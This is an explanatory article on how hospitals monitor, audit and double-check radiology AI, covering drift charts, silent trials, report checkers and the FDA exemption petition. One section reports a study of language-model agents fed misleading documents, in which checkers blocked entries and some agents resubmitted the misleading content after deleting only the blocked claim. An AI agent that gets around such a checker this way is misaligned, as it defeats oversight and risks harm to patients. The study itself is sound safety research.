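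A model's predictions can change with the software that runs it. PACS-AI is an open platform that hospitals install on their own computers to run imaging models. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* that different versions of PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, gave inconsistent results because they processed images differently. The team now supplies each model with 10 benchmark exams, and a hospital must reproduce the original predictions before it puts the model into use. Rerunning the benchmark after every software update would take minutes and catch this kind of fault, but not a problem with a new scanner, because the benchmark images never change.

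### Scores and control charts

The distribution of scores is the quickest way to tell that a threshold is wrong. In the London trial, the researchers had no cancer outcomes after two weeks, so they used the AI's recall rate as a substitute and raised the thresholds. The AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 4.7% at both. This worked because the initial error was large. The rates varied considerably from week to week, which would make a gradual drift much harder to see.

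If a hospital ran a fresh test every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. It would also discard the evidence from earlier months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up small deviations until they reach a limit:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

The running total S starts at zero and cannot go below it. Each new scan t adds a weight w, which is positive if the model flags the scan and negative if it doesn't. In a version that adjusts for the type of patient, the weights are:

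wₜ = ln(R / (1 − pₜ + R·pₜ)) if the model flags the scan

wₜ = ln(1 / (1 − pₜ + R·pₜ)) if it does not

Here pₜ is the chance that the model would have flagged this patient before any change, estimated from details such as age and sex. R is the change to look for in the odds of a flag, so R = 2 means the odds double. Suppose the model normally flags 10% of scans. Each flag then adds 0.60 and each unflagged scan subtracts 0.095. At the normal rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total stays near zero. If the odds double, the model flags 18% of scans and the total rises by about 0.03 per scan. With a limit of h = 4, the alarm would come after roughly 100 scans. A lower limit would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

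In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used this chart in a simulated deployment of two commercial chest X-ray products in the British health service. On 898 X-rays from one site, the chart raised alarms for three findings with one product and for one finding with the other. The study had no confirmed diagnoses, so nobody knows whether these alarms reflected real problems. Some may have been due to chance, because the researchers ran many charts without correcting for their number.

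The same study also flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual. About 90% of these had a real quality issue, such as poor positioning, so the method is useful for finding bad X-rays. The researchers calculated the threshold from the same X-rays in a way that would always flag slightly under a tenth of them, so the number flagged is not evidence of drift.

Once a hospital knows that scores have shifted, it may be able to correct them without waiting for diagnoses. Roschewitz and colleagues adjusted the scores from a new scanner until their distribution matched the original scanner's, and about 250 cases were enough to do this. On one unfamiliar scanner, the adjustment raised sensitivity plus specificity minus one from 0.30 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

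The method assumes that the new patients resemble the old ones. If more of the new patients have cancer, a good model should produce more high scores, and the correction would wrongly lower those scores. A new threshold also cannot help when the model ranks patients badly. In the Swiss study, giving the Philips machine its own threshold raised the number of cancers flagged from 23 to 27 of 35, but ordinary double reading had found 33. Blum and colleagues therefore suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the AI. Hospitals also may not be free to make such corrections themselves. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends local calibration only where the product supports it and the law permits it.

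### When the report is no longer independent

Hospitals cannot measure an AI's sensitivity in real time, so five radiology societies suggest in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* comparing its output with the radiologist's final report. This is cheap and quick. It works reasonably well if the radiologist has not seen the AI's output, but becomes misleading once the AI influences the report.

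Suppose 100 women have cancer. The AI flags 80 of them, and the radiologists agree with every flag. The table illustrates the effect on monitoring by applying the rates from the experiment by Taib and colleagues to the 20 cancers the AI missed. Radiologists find 71% of these when they read alone and 39% when they read with the software.

| | Radiologists read without AI | Radiologists read with AI |
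|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI flags | 80 | 80 |
| Cancers only the radiologists find | 14 | 8 |
| Cancers both miss | 6 | 12 |
| AI's sensitivity according to the reports | 80 of 94 (85%) | 80 of 88 (91%) |
| AI's true sensitivity | 80% | 80% |

The AI appears to have improved from 85% to 91% only because the radiologists became less vigilant. The AI itself has not changed, and twice as many women leave with an undetected cancer. Draft reports make the problem worse, because a draft that a radiologist signs unchanged matches the final report even when it is wrong.

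A trend in how often readers agree with the AI is also ambiguous. Luis and colleagues had four readers at each of two sites accept or reject the AI's findings in 10 sessions over three months. Agreement stayed about the same at the site where experienced radiographers had dedicated sessions. At the other site, where trainee doctors fitted the task around clinical and on-call work, modelled agreement rose from about 70% to just over 80%. No individual reader's results crossed the study's control limits. The trainees may have been tired and stopped checking, or they may have learned when the AI was reliable. Without confirmed diagnoses, it is impossible to tell which from the data.

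Disagreements between radiologists and the AI are still worth recording, because each one is a possible error that someone can investigate the same day. A rising disagreement rate deserves attention, but a falling rate is evidence of safety only if radiologists still read some cases independently of the AI.

### How long confirmed outcomes take

Confirmed diagnoses can settle the question, but screening produces them slowly. Suppose a site screens 1,000 women a month, six of whom have cancer, and its AI's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%. The number of cancers needed to detect the drop with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, is:

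n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, n is about 86 cancers. At six cancers a month, the site needs more than 14 months to collect them. If the programme invites women every two years, the site must then wait another two years for interval cancers among the last women screened. It therefore has its result more than three years after the drop. By then the site will have screened about 230 women with cancer, and the AI will have missed about 23 more of them than it would have at its old sensitivity. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would require 316 cancers, which would take more than four years of screening, followed by the same two-year wait.

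Counting only the cancers found at screening avoids the wait but makes the AI look much better than it is. The Google system's sensitivity was 91.3% by that measure, but 54.1% with the full follow-up. A site could still use the screening-only figure to look for sudden changes, if its staff remember that it leaves out cancers found later. But radiologists who read with the AI also influence which cancers are found at screening, so the figure has the same weakness as measuring the AI's agreement with their reports.

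Monitoring is even harder for small groups of patients. The Google study's researchers estimate that checking whether AI and human sensitivity differ by more than five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. If one woman in ten at the example site belonged to a group, and screening found every cancer, collecting 150 cancers from that group would take more than 20 years.

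Pooling data from ten sites of this size would shorten the time needed to see 86 cancers to about six weeks, although the wait for interval cancers would be just as long. But if a new scanner reduced sensitivity from 90% to 80% at only one of the ten, the pooled figure would fall to 89%, a drop that would be easy to miss. A shared database is most useful when it records the scanner and software version for each exam, so that analysts can combine all the sites that made the same change.

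### What existing systems have caught

The Mayo Clinic provides the most concrete evidence of monitoring that caught real failures. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 models that the clinic developed and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Staff chart how often each model runs, along with technical failures, scanner settings and patient characteristics.

The weekly count dropped to zero for two models. One, which maps nerve pathways on brain MRI, had stopped receiving scans because someone had renamed the relevant image series. A change to the clinic's computer systems had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning. A third model, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on scans from new photon-counting CT machines. Individual complaints had revealed no pattern, but an annual review showed that the images were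 too large or the slices too thin. When the model failed, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case instead of 19.

In all three cases the software produced no result, which is the easiest failure to detect. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often reported missing results. The clinic still depends on staff to notice and report wrong results. For three models, it can also compare the AI's outlines with specialists' corrected versions.

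PACS-AI has a similar record. It is installed at six Canadian institutions, four of which use it mainly on old scans. At the Montreal Heart Institute, where it analyses X-ray films of the heart's arteries, 92 of 607 jobs failed over about six weeks in summer 2026. The platform recorded that each failure occurred because the study did not contain the type of images the model needed.

The institute also asks doctors to rate the results. Over 13 weeks they gave 638 ratings, 78.1% positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 cited a clinically important missed finding. But the ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports. Kadoury and colleagues warn that doctors review flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so the agreement rate is a biased estimate of accuracy. The platform also logs the data needed to detect input drift, but the paper does not report how well this works.

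The stakes are higher for ATMON, the monitoring system behind Vara's certificate for autonomous reporting. According to Vara, ATMON sets each site's operating point and tracks mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. Returning a site to full human reading when these signals leave set limits is sensible, since a false alarm only adds reading time.

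Vara says it has tracked every clinical case since 2019, but its two announcements don't give the limits, the number of times a site has returned to full reading, or the share of real failures that ATMON detects. The share of exams cleared should react quickly to a wrong threshold after a change of scanner, much as recall did in London. Cancer detection is a much weaker signal. At the example site, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would reduce the average number of cancers found from 5.4 to 4.8 a month, but chance alone makes the monthly number vary between about 2 and 10. Returning to human reading also protects only the women screened afterwards, so someone would have to reread the exams that the AI had cleared before the alarm.

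The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched a registry called Assess-AI in November 2024 to compare the same or similar products across hospitals. It collects patient characteristics, exam details, AI results and information from radiologists' reports. Sites can compare their figures with national benchmarks and with those of similar facilities. ACR says the registry also monitors imaging equipment, protocols and software versions, which are needed to trace a problem to a particular change.

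However, the registry mainly measures performance by agreement with radiology reports, so it has the problem described in the table above. If radiologists everywhere defer to a product, the national benchmark will also be too favourable. The registry should be better at showing that one hospital differs from the others than at showing that all of them share an error. The ACR's descriptions cover the data and services it provides, but not how many failures the registry has found or missed.

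### How many hospitals monitor at all

Few hospitals seem to have monitoring of this kind. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were fully live in the Assess-AI registry, with dozens more preparing to join. A wider ACR programme on the use of AI had 22 health systems with 965 facilities, but its members do not necessarily send data to the registry. DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* reports that the ACR has since published the registry's technical framework and approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which includes guidance on monitoring.

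*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* interviewed 16 radiologists and found that few had robust monitoring in place. Periodic manual reviews of past cases were popular, while automated and statistical methods were uncommon. Sixteen interviews are too few to estimate a national rate, but the result fits the view in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) that most departments lack the staff and infrastructure for sustained monitoring.

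Even a working monitoring system can lose its data. In the British simulation, the platform kept the raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers tried to extract one site's data after that period and could no longer analyse its images or AI scores. A screening programme that waits two or three years for interval cancers has to keep every score, threshold and software version for at least that long so that it can compare them with the eventual diagnoses.

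## Tests and second checks that expose errors inspection misses

Monitoring detects changes in a model already in clinical use. A hospital can also look for errors by testing the model before anyone relies on it and by adding second checks to daily work.

### The audit before use

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, describe a procedure for finding the worst mistakes a model could make, instead of measuring how well it does on average. It has five steps:

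1. The auditors write down what the software is for and how it should improve care.
2. They trace a scan's path through the hospital and list what could go wrong along the way, a method that engineers call failure modes and effects analysis. They score each possible failure for how much harm it would do, how often it would happen and how easily staff would detect it. The combined scores show what to test first.
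3. They collect test data, the model's outputs and any earlier evaluations.
4. They review the model's errors as a set, compare groups of patients and try difficult or altered images.
5. They decide whether to use the model, restrict it, change its threshold or reject it. They can also agree on a minimum performance below which the hospital will switch it off.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, audited a model that detects hip fractures. They dropped the score for how easily staff would detect each failure, because staff could not easily have detected most of them in the existing workflow and nearly every risk would have scored the same.

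The model had an AUC of 0.994 on 400 X-rays from Adelaide, half of them with fractures, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. The planned comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing alarming. A radiologist then looked at all ten of the model's errors together and noticed that several showed abnormal bones or joints. The researchers went back through the 400 images and found six hips with such abnormalities, some of them deformed by Paget's disease. The model was wrong on three of those six, compared with 2.5% of all the images.

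Six cases are too few to measure the error rate, which could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Liu and colleagues treat a result like this as a preliminary finding to confirm in a larger sample. The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would have easily spotted.

The researchers then tried the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.980, but at the Adelaide threshold the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures, and its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 brought sensitivity back to 97.4% but reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have approved the model at a threshold where it missed a quarter of fractures.

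Such an audit can expose wrong thresholds and subgroup failures if the test set includes the relevant patients. It requires a few hundred local scans with reliable diagnoses, and auditors who understand both the clinic and the software, which is a rare combination. The auditors don't need the model's code. According to Liu and colleagues, they can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and checking the results, and developers should let hospitals do this.

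The hip model had not yet entered clinical use, so the study shows that an audit can find serious faults but does not show how often hospitals' own audits find them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health systems oversee AI, found little direct evidence on how they monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### Altered images

In a stress test, the auditor changes one thing in a scan and checks whether the model's score changes. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, swapped the left and right markers on chest X-rays. The swap should not affect the score, so a different score would show that the model relies on a shortcut. An auditor can also make a change that should affect the score, such as pasting in a tumour, to find abnormalities the model misses. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* compares tests on synthetic data to phantoms,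 the artificial objects that hospitals scan to check their scanners. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends testing the model on images with severe metal artefacts and unusual anatomy before it influences care.

These tests take little effort, and many need no confirmed diagnosis because the auditor compares each scan with an altered copy of itself. But they cover only the changes someone thought to test, and a clumsy edit can shift the score for reasons that would never arise in a patient. The best evidence for them comes from research models, not products used in hospitals.

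Developers can also test whether a model's internal signals reveal which hospital or scanner an image came from, as *Toward universal representations of the living* proposes. If the signals do, the model may be using the hospital as a shortcut, but the test doesn't prove that it is. Hospitals can rarely run this test on a commercial product because they lack access to its internal signals.

### Silent trials

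A Toronto team built a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUC on stored images was 0.90. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) then ran it on new patients from August to December 2020 without showing doctors the results. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model flagged all 523 kidneys, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

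The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, so the team first gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney. That raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, which lose some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84 with no new training data. After retraining, the model's AUC was about 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

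No test on the stored JPEGs could have revealed this fault. Doctors would soon have noticed a model that flagged every child, but a fault that pushed all the scores down would have been much harder to spot.

Silent trials are good at exposing technical faults and thresholds that don't fit, like those found in the London breast screening trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that also began with a silent trial and used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents. These trials delay clinical use by several months, and someone has to find out what each patient had. They will usually end before slow diagnoses, such as interval cancers, are known.

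A silent trial also can't show how doctors will react to the software, because they never see its output. A model can therefore pass a silent trial and still lead radiologists to overlook the cancers it misses. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent trials can't directly measure savings in workload or reporting time either.

Many silent trials are weaker than the one in Toronto. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical scores such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the AI's outputs against doctors' findings about the clinic's patients. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants the trials to be mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

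### Turning away unsuitable scans and uncertain cases

Once a model is in use, the first check on each scan is whether the model should read it. The hip-fracture model, for instance, could not handle metal implants, so separate networks identified and removed images containing them, which excluded 27% of the hips in the Adelaide collection. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, used data from 39 centres in seven countries to develop tools for checking chest X-rays. In the British simulation by Luis and colleagues, most of the X-rays that the software flagged as unusual had a quality problem.

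These filters catch poor positioning, the wrong body part or an implant the model was never trained on, but not a faint fracture on a technically perfect X-ray. Radiologists have to read the scans these filters reject, so a hospital needs to arrange this in advance, as *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends for brain MRI. Otherwise a rejected scan could wait unread.

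A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Researchers call this selective prediction. The model gives each answer a confidence score and keeps only the answers above a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

A stricter confidence threshold makes a model answer fewer cases and, if its confidence scores are reliable, lowers the error rate among the cases it does answer. *When should we trust the annotation* (2026) explains this trade-off for software that identifies molecules. Suppose a radiology model makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans, then declines the 200 scans on which it is least confident. Its error rate on the remaining 800 scans falls below the original 5% only if the declined scans contained more than 10 of the errors.

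| | Scans answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Model declines 200, including 30 of its errors | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Model declines 200, but its confidence is unrelated to its errors | 800 | 40 | 5% |

In the last row, radiologists read 200 extra scans and the remaining answers are no more accurate than before.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does compared with an extra human reading. If a missed diagnosis does 20 times as much harm as an extra reading, the model should decline a case whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds one in 20. This rule works only if the model's confidence scores are accurate probabilities, which they often aren't.

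Abstention can work well on ordinary photographs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which a network declined 40% of the images and, on the rest, left the correct label out of its top five guesses only 2% of the time. In radiology, autonomous reporting is already a form of abstention, because the software issues a result only when an exam scores as clearly normal. But abstention cannot expose confident mistakes, such as those of the vision-language models that ruled out every pneumothorax with no sign of uncertainty.

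### A second model

A second reader, human or machine, helps only with errors that the first one does not share. Suppose two readers each miss 10% of cancers. If their errors are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, which is 1%. If their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), and p is the share that each reader misses, the formula is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

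| Correlation between the readers' errors | Cancers both miss, per 1,000 | Of the first reader's 100 misses, found by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5% of cancers, more than five times as many as with independent errors.

Some correlation between readers' errors is almost inevitable, because a faint cancer is hard for everyone to find. If reconstruction software removes a lesion from the image, every reader who relies on that image will miss it. Two models trained on labels from the same radiologists' reports may also learn the same mistakes.

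The correlation is hard to measure because an error that both readers make produces no disagreement. In the Stockholm study by Dembrower and colleagues, the AI and the pair of radiologists found 269 cancers between them, and both found 227 of these. If their errors were independent, both would have missed only about two more cancers. The number could be much higher if their errors were correlated, and the study's data can't show whether they were. Discussion between readers doesn't solve this problem. In German breast screening, as Eisemann and colleagues describe it, the readers hold a consensus conference only if at least one of them finds the exam suspicious.

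Still, a second model can find what radiologists miss. The strongest example is the AI that rechecked reported chest X-rays and led radiologists to 35 missed findings. The main drawback is false alarms. *Emergency Teleradiology* describes a hospital's own tool for detecting bleeding on head CT. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 85.3%. In routine use it occasionally found a subtle bleed that the radiologist had missed, but most of the time its false alerts were annoying and distracting.

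If 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed and the radiologist misses two, a tool with these figures would raise about 140 false alarms. Even if the tool found both missed bleeds, someone would have to review about 70 false alarms for each one.

The choice of second model also matters. In *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation*, the general-purpose model found more cancers than breast radiologists did in women who later had a biopsy. But it also flagged many harmless findings and was only moderately accurate at identifying the correct breast, so a radiologist could be directed to the wrong breast even when the model was right that cancer was present.

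Another option is to use the AI's opinion only in uncertain cases. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested this on stored mammograms by combining the radiologist's and the AI's decisions in those cases. Sensitivity rose from 54.8% without AI to 83.9%, and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. If either reader's suspicion is enough to flag a case, adding a reader cannot reduce false alarms, so the gain in specificity must have another source, such as radiologists changing their own answers with the AI's help.

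### Checking the text of reports

Language models can also proofread finished reports. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 95,582 real X-ray, CT and MRI reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports and senior ones had reviewed them. Two other senior radiologists then read the text of every report and found at least one error in 4.6%.

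The researchers compared five language models on 10,000 of the reports and ran the best one, Qwen3, on the full set. It flagged 99% of the reports with errors and correctly passed 99% of the others. Ninety per cent of its flags were right, with about 490 false alarms among roughly 4,900. It did best on slips such as wrong units, but a quarter of its flags for contradictions between the description and the conclusion were wrong. The full set apparently included the 10,000 reports used to choose the model, which may have inflated the results slightly.

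Balanced accuracy, which gives each type of error equal weight, was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at a second, which had 44,839 reports. The researchers estimate a running cost of $0.00035 to $0.00347 per report, or at most about $330 for the whole Kunming set, excluding installation, maintenance and the time radiologists spend on flags.

Three radiologists checked 300 of the faulty reports and identified 45% to 67% of the errors, while Qwen3 identified 96%. The radiologists also had to assign each error to the right category, so they may have noticed more errors than these scores reflect.

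The test covered only errors detectable from the text. Wang and colleagues count a finding as omitted when it appears in one part of the report but not in another. If a draft never mentions a patient's lung nodule, the report is consistent and the checker has nothing to flag. An invented fracture that appears in both the description and the conclusion would also pass.

Live use provides some evidence that report checking works. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller language model that checks each report when a radiologist at a Wuhan hospital submits it. The share of finished reports with errors fell from 4.19% in the year before the hospital introduced the model to 0.85% in the 16 months after. Almost all the errors were misspellings, but mix-ups of left and right also fell, from about 64 to 24 per 100,000 reports.

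The study had no comparison group without the software. The 1.4 million reports were too many to read by hand, so the software probably counted the errors, in which case the count leaves out any it cannot detect. In a separate set of 1,000 reports that radiologists had annotated, the software found 437 of 506 errors (86%) and wrongly flagged 58 reports. It found only 27 of 35 left-right mix-ups.

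In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, Hartsock, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested an AI report checker that runs on a hospital's own computers. It flagged 14.1% of 638 CT reports. Two radiologists reviewed 45 reports, 41 of them flagged, and agreed that five of the flags for contradictory text were false. In another report, the software mistook a research coordinator's name for the patient's and flagged a mismatch with the patient's sex. Only four of the reviewed reports were unflagged, so the study provides little evidence about the errors the checker missed.

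### Checking software before it changes the record

Some language models now work as agents that write directly into hospital systems. A hospital can check each entry before the software saves it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) compares fixed rules with a second language model for this check.

Researchers wrote 48 fictional cases in which an agent had to record who had been told about a finding, prepare notes for a cancer meeting or update a follow-up appointment. For 43 of the cases, they made a second version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Six language models each worked through every version under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 runs. Errors counted as high-severity if they could immediately affect the patient's care.

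| Protection | Runs with a high-severity error | Entries blocked | Blocks that prevented an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic access controls | 19.4% | 0 | – |
| Plus 11 fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 71 (36%) |
| Plus a language-model checker | 13.2% | 595 | 191 (32%) |

The rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was the latest version. The rules' effect on serious errors could be due to chance. The language model checked for claims that went beyond the evidence, and adding it to the rules reduced serious errors by a further 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.3). Together the two checks prevented about a third of the serious errors.

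About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. They did not noticeably reduce the number of tasks completed correctly, because the agents could revise a blocked entry, but in a hospital each one would require another attempt or take up a person's time. A serious error remained in 24% of the runs that had a correct block, sometimes because the agent deleted only the blocked claim and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

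These results are also the closest evidence here on correlated errors between language models. With basic access controls, all six agents made a serious error in the same three cases, and none did in 21 others. If their errors had been independent, it would have been unlikely for all six to make one in even a single case. When the researchers replaced the checker with a much more capable model for two of the agents, errors did not fall further. The agents usually read the misleading document and treated it as accurate, and a checker that reads the same plausible document can make the same mistake.

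The cases were synthetic and contained only text, so the error rates don't carry over to a real department. The study also did not test whether any of these checks can catch a misread scan.

### Rereading a random sample

Someone has to reread scans without knowing the first result to find the ones that both the software and the routine checks got wrong. Rereading every scan would cancel the time the software saves, so a hospital would reread a random sample.

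Suppose a breast screening programme rereads n exams that the AI cleared and finds no missed cancer. The true miss rate p may still be above zero. The highest rate that is compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Exams reread, no miss found | Highest plausible miss rate | Missed cancers possible among 50,000 cleared exams | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
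|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 per 1,000 | 500 | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 50 | 25 hours |
| 8,300 | 0.36 per 1,000 | 18 | 69 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.1 per 1,000 | 5 | 250 hours |

In the earlier example of autonomous screening, the AI missed 18 cancers among 50,000 cleared exams, or 0.36 per 1,000. An audit of 3,000 exams that found no missed cancers would rule out the lottery from the same example, which missed six per 1,000, but it could not distinguish the AI from a system that misses almost three times as many. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.36 per 1,000, the programme would have to reread about 8,300 exams and find no missed cancers. At a true rate of 0.36 per 1,000, a sample of that size would contain three missed cancers on average, so a clean result is likely only if the software misses considerably fewer.

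The calculation also assumes that the second reader finds every visible cancer. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers working without AI found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed. At that rate, the sample would have to grow from 8,300 to about 11,700.

The main drawback of rereading is the recalls it causes, more than the reading time. Eisemann and colleagues studied German radiologists reading exams tagged as normal. At the rates they found, rereading 8,300 exams would lead to about 97 recalls and detect one or two cancers. Their study is also the best available evidence that rereading exposes misses, though many of the radiologists could see the "normal" tag.

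The programme could keep the reading blind by mixing the cleared exams into the ordinary queue with the AI's result hidden. Adding some known cancers would show how many the readers miss. The sample of cleared exams should be random. Exams that scored just below the threshold would probably yield more misses per hour of reading, but a sample of only those would leave out cancers the model scored far below the threshold and could not give the overall miss rate.

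Small hospitals may never have enough exams to audit software that clears X-rays. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day and lets software clear 8.5% of them would need about 16 months to collect 8,300 cleared X-rays, and it would have to reread every one. Draft reports are easier to audit because errors in them are more common. If 2% of signed reports contain a significant error, a radiologist who rereads 500 scans without seeing the draft should find about ten, enough to put the true rate between roughly 1% and 4%. Rereading would also expose findings that the report omits entirely, which the text checkers cannot detect.

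## What regulators require, and who answers for a missed error

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most of the detection, diagnosis and triage software in hospitals is in Class II, the middle one. A Class II device has to meet "special controls", which are requirements for its type, such as performance standards or monitoring after sale. A company normally needs 510(k) clearance before selling one. But the FDA can exempt a type of device from 510(k) review if it decides the review isn't needed to assure safety and effectiveness.

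The agency has used the same four factors to make that decision since 1998, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). The type of device should have no significant history of false claims or inherent risks. The characteristics that make it safe and effective should be well established, and changes to it should be unlikely to move it into another class. Finally, if a change could affect safety, users must be able to notice it easily before it harms anyone, whether by looking at the device or through routine tests. The exception is a change that would not make injury or a wrong diagnosis materially more likely.

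A fault in software is harder for a user to notice than a wobble in a new examination table. In the Norwegian comparison of two versions of a mammography product, some cancers that got the top score from the older version scored lower in the update, and a radiologist using only the new version would have had no way of knowing.

### A petition to skip the review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian developer, petitioned the FDA for a partial exemption. The petition covered software for detection, for diagnosing suspected cancers, for both, and for triage, but not for image reconstruction. The covered types make up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices, according to *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

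A company with one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have sold new products of either kind without another 510(k) review. For triage software, Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, only an earlier triage clearance would have counted. Companies could still have used the ordinary route.

In return, Harrison.ai offered new safeguards. Manufacturers would monitor how their products performed after sale, let hospitals export the AI's results and put the instructions inside the software. They would sell only to sites that trained their staff on the device, and the main users would have to be able to read the images without the AI. Inspections, complaint handling and adverse event reporting would have continued as before.

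The petition argued that licensed radiologists readily notice changes that affect safety because they look at the images that accompany the software's output or because routine testing reveals the changes.

Harrison.ai's main concern was access. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it describes radiologists in Sydney and London using tools that check for more than 100 findings, while the company has US clearance for 13 findings on chest X-rays and head CT. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. In rural areas, an X-ray taken at night may wait a long time to be read.

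Other developers made similar complaints. Quibim said that US rules push companies to seek clearance for single findings, although radiologists have to look for everything at once. Lunit argued that repeating the clearance process for each minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety and delays patients' access, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

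These companies stood to save money, but delay can also harm patients. If a tool reliably finds disease that radiologists overlook, each month without it means more missed diagnoses. But Harrison.ai's comparison of which products are on sale in each country doesn't show that the tools are that reliable, or that patients in Sydney or London do better as a result.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA received 48 comments on the petition, by Harrison.ai's count. Most opposed it, including those from the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging and the Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations. One AI vendor, RevealDx, also asked the FDA to reject the petition.

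The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) also opposed it. RSNA (2026) warned that failures of radiology AI "may be silent" and appear as missed findings or delayed diagnoses, whereas conventional devices often break down visibly. It also rejected the idea that clearance of one product is a reason to trust the company's next one. A model's performance on mammograms is weak evidence of how well the same company's software will find lung nodules, because the images, patients and typical errors all differ.

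The American College of Radiology (2026) listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition, but did not ask the agency to refuse it outright. One was that a company's earlier clearance should exempt a new product only if it was for a similar task, type of scan and part of the body. Clearance for a chest X-ray tool would then not exempt a chest CT tool, and clearance for a narrow neural network would not exempt a general-purpose foundation model. The college also pointed out that the summaries the FDA publishes after each 510(k) review are the main public source on how a product performs. Exempt products would have no such summaries, so the college asked for a public replacement.

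The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026, a few weeks before its 180-day deadline to reply. If it had missed that deadline, the petition would have succeeded automatically by law. Carey describes the agency's 16-page letter in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

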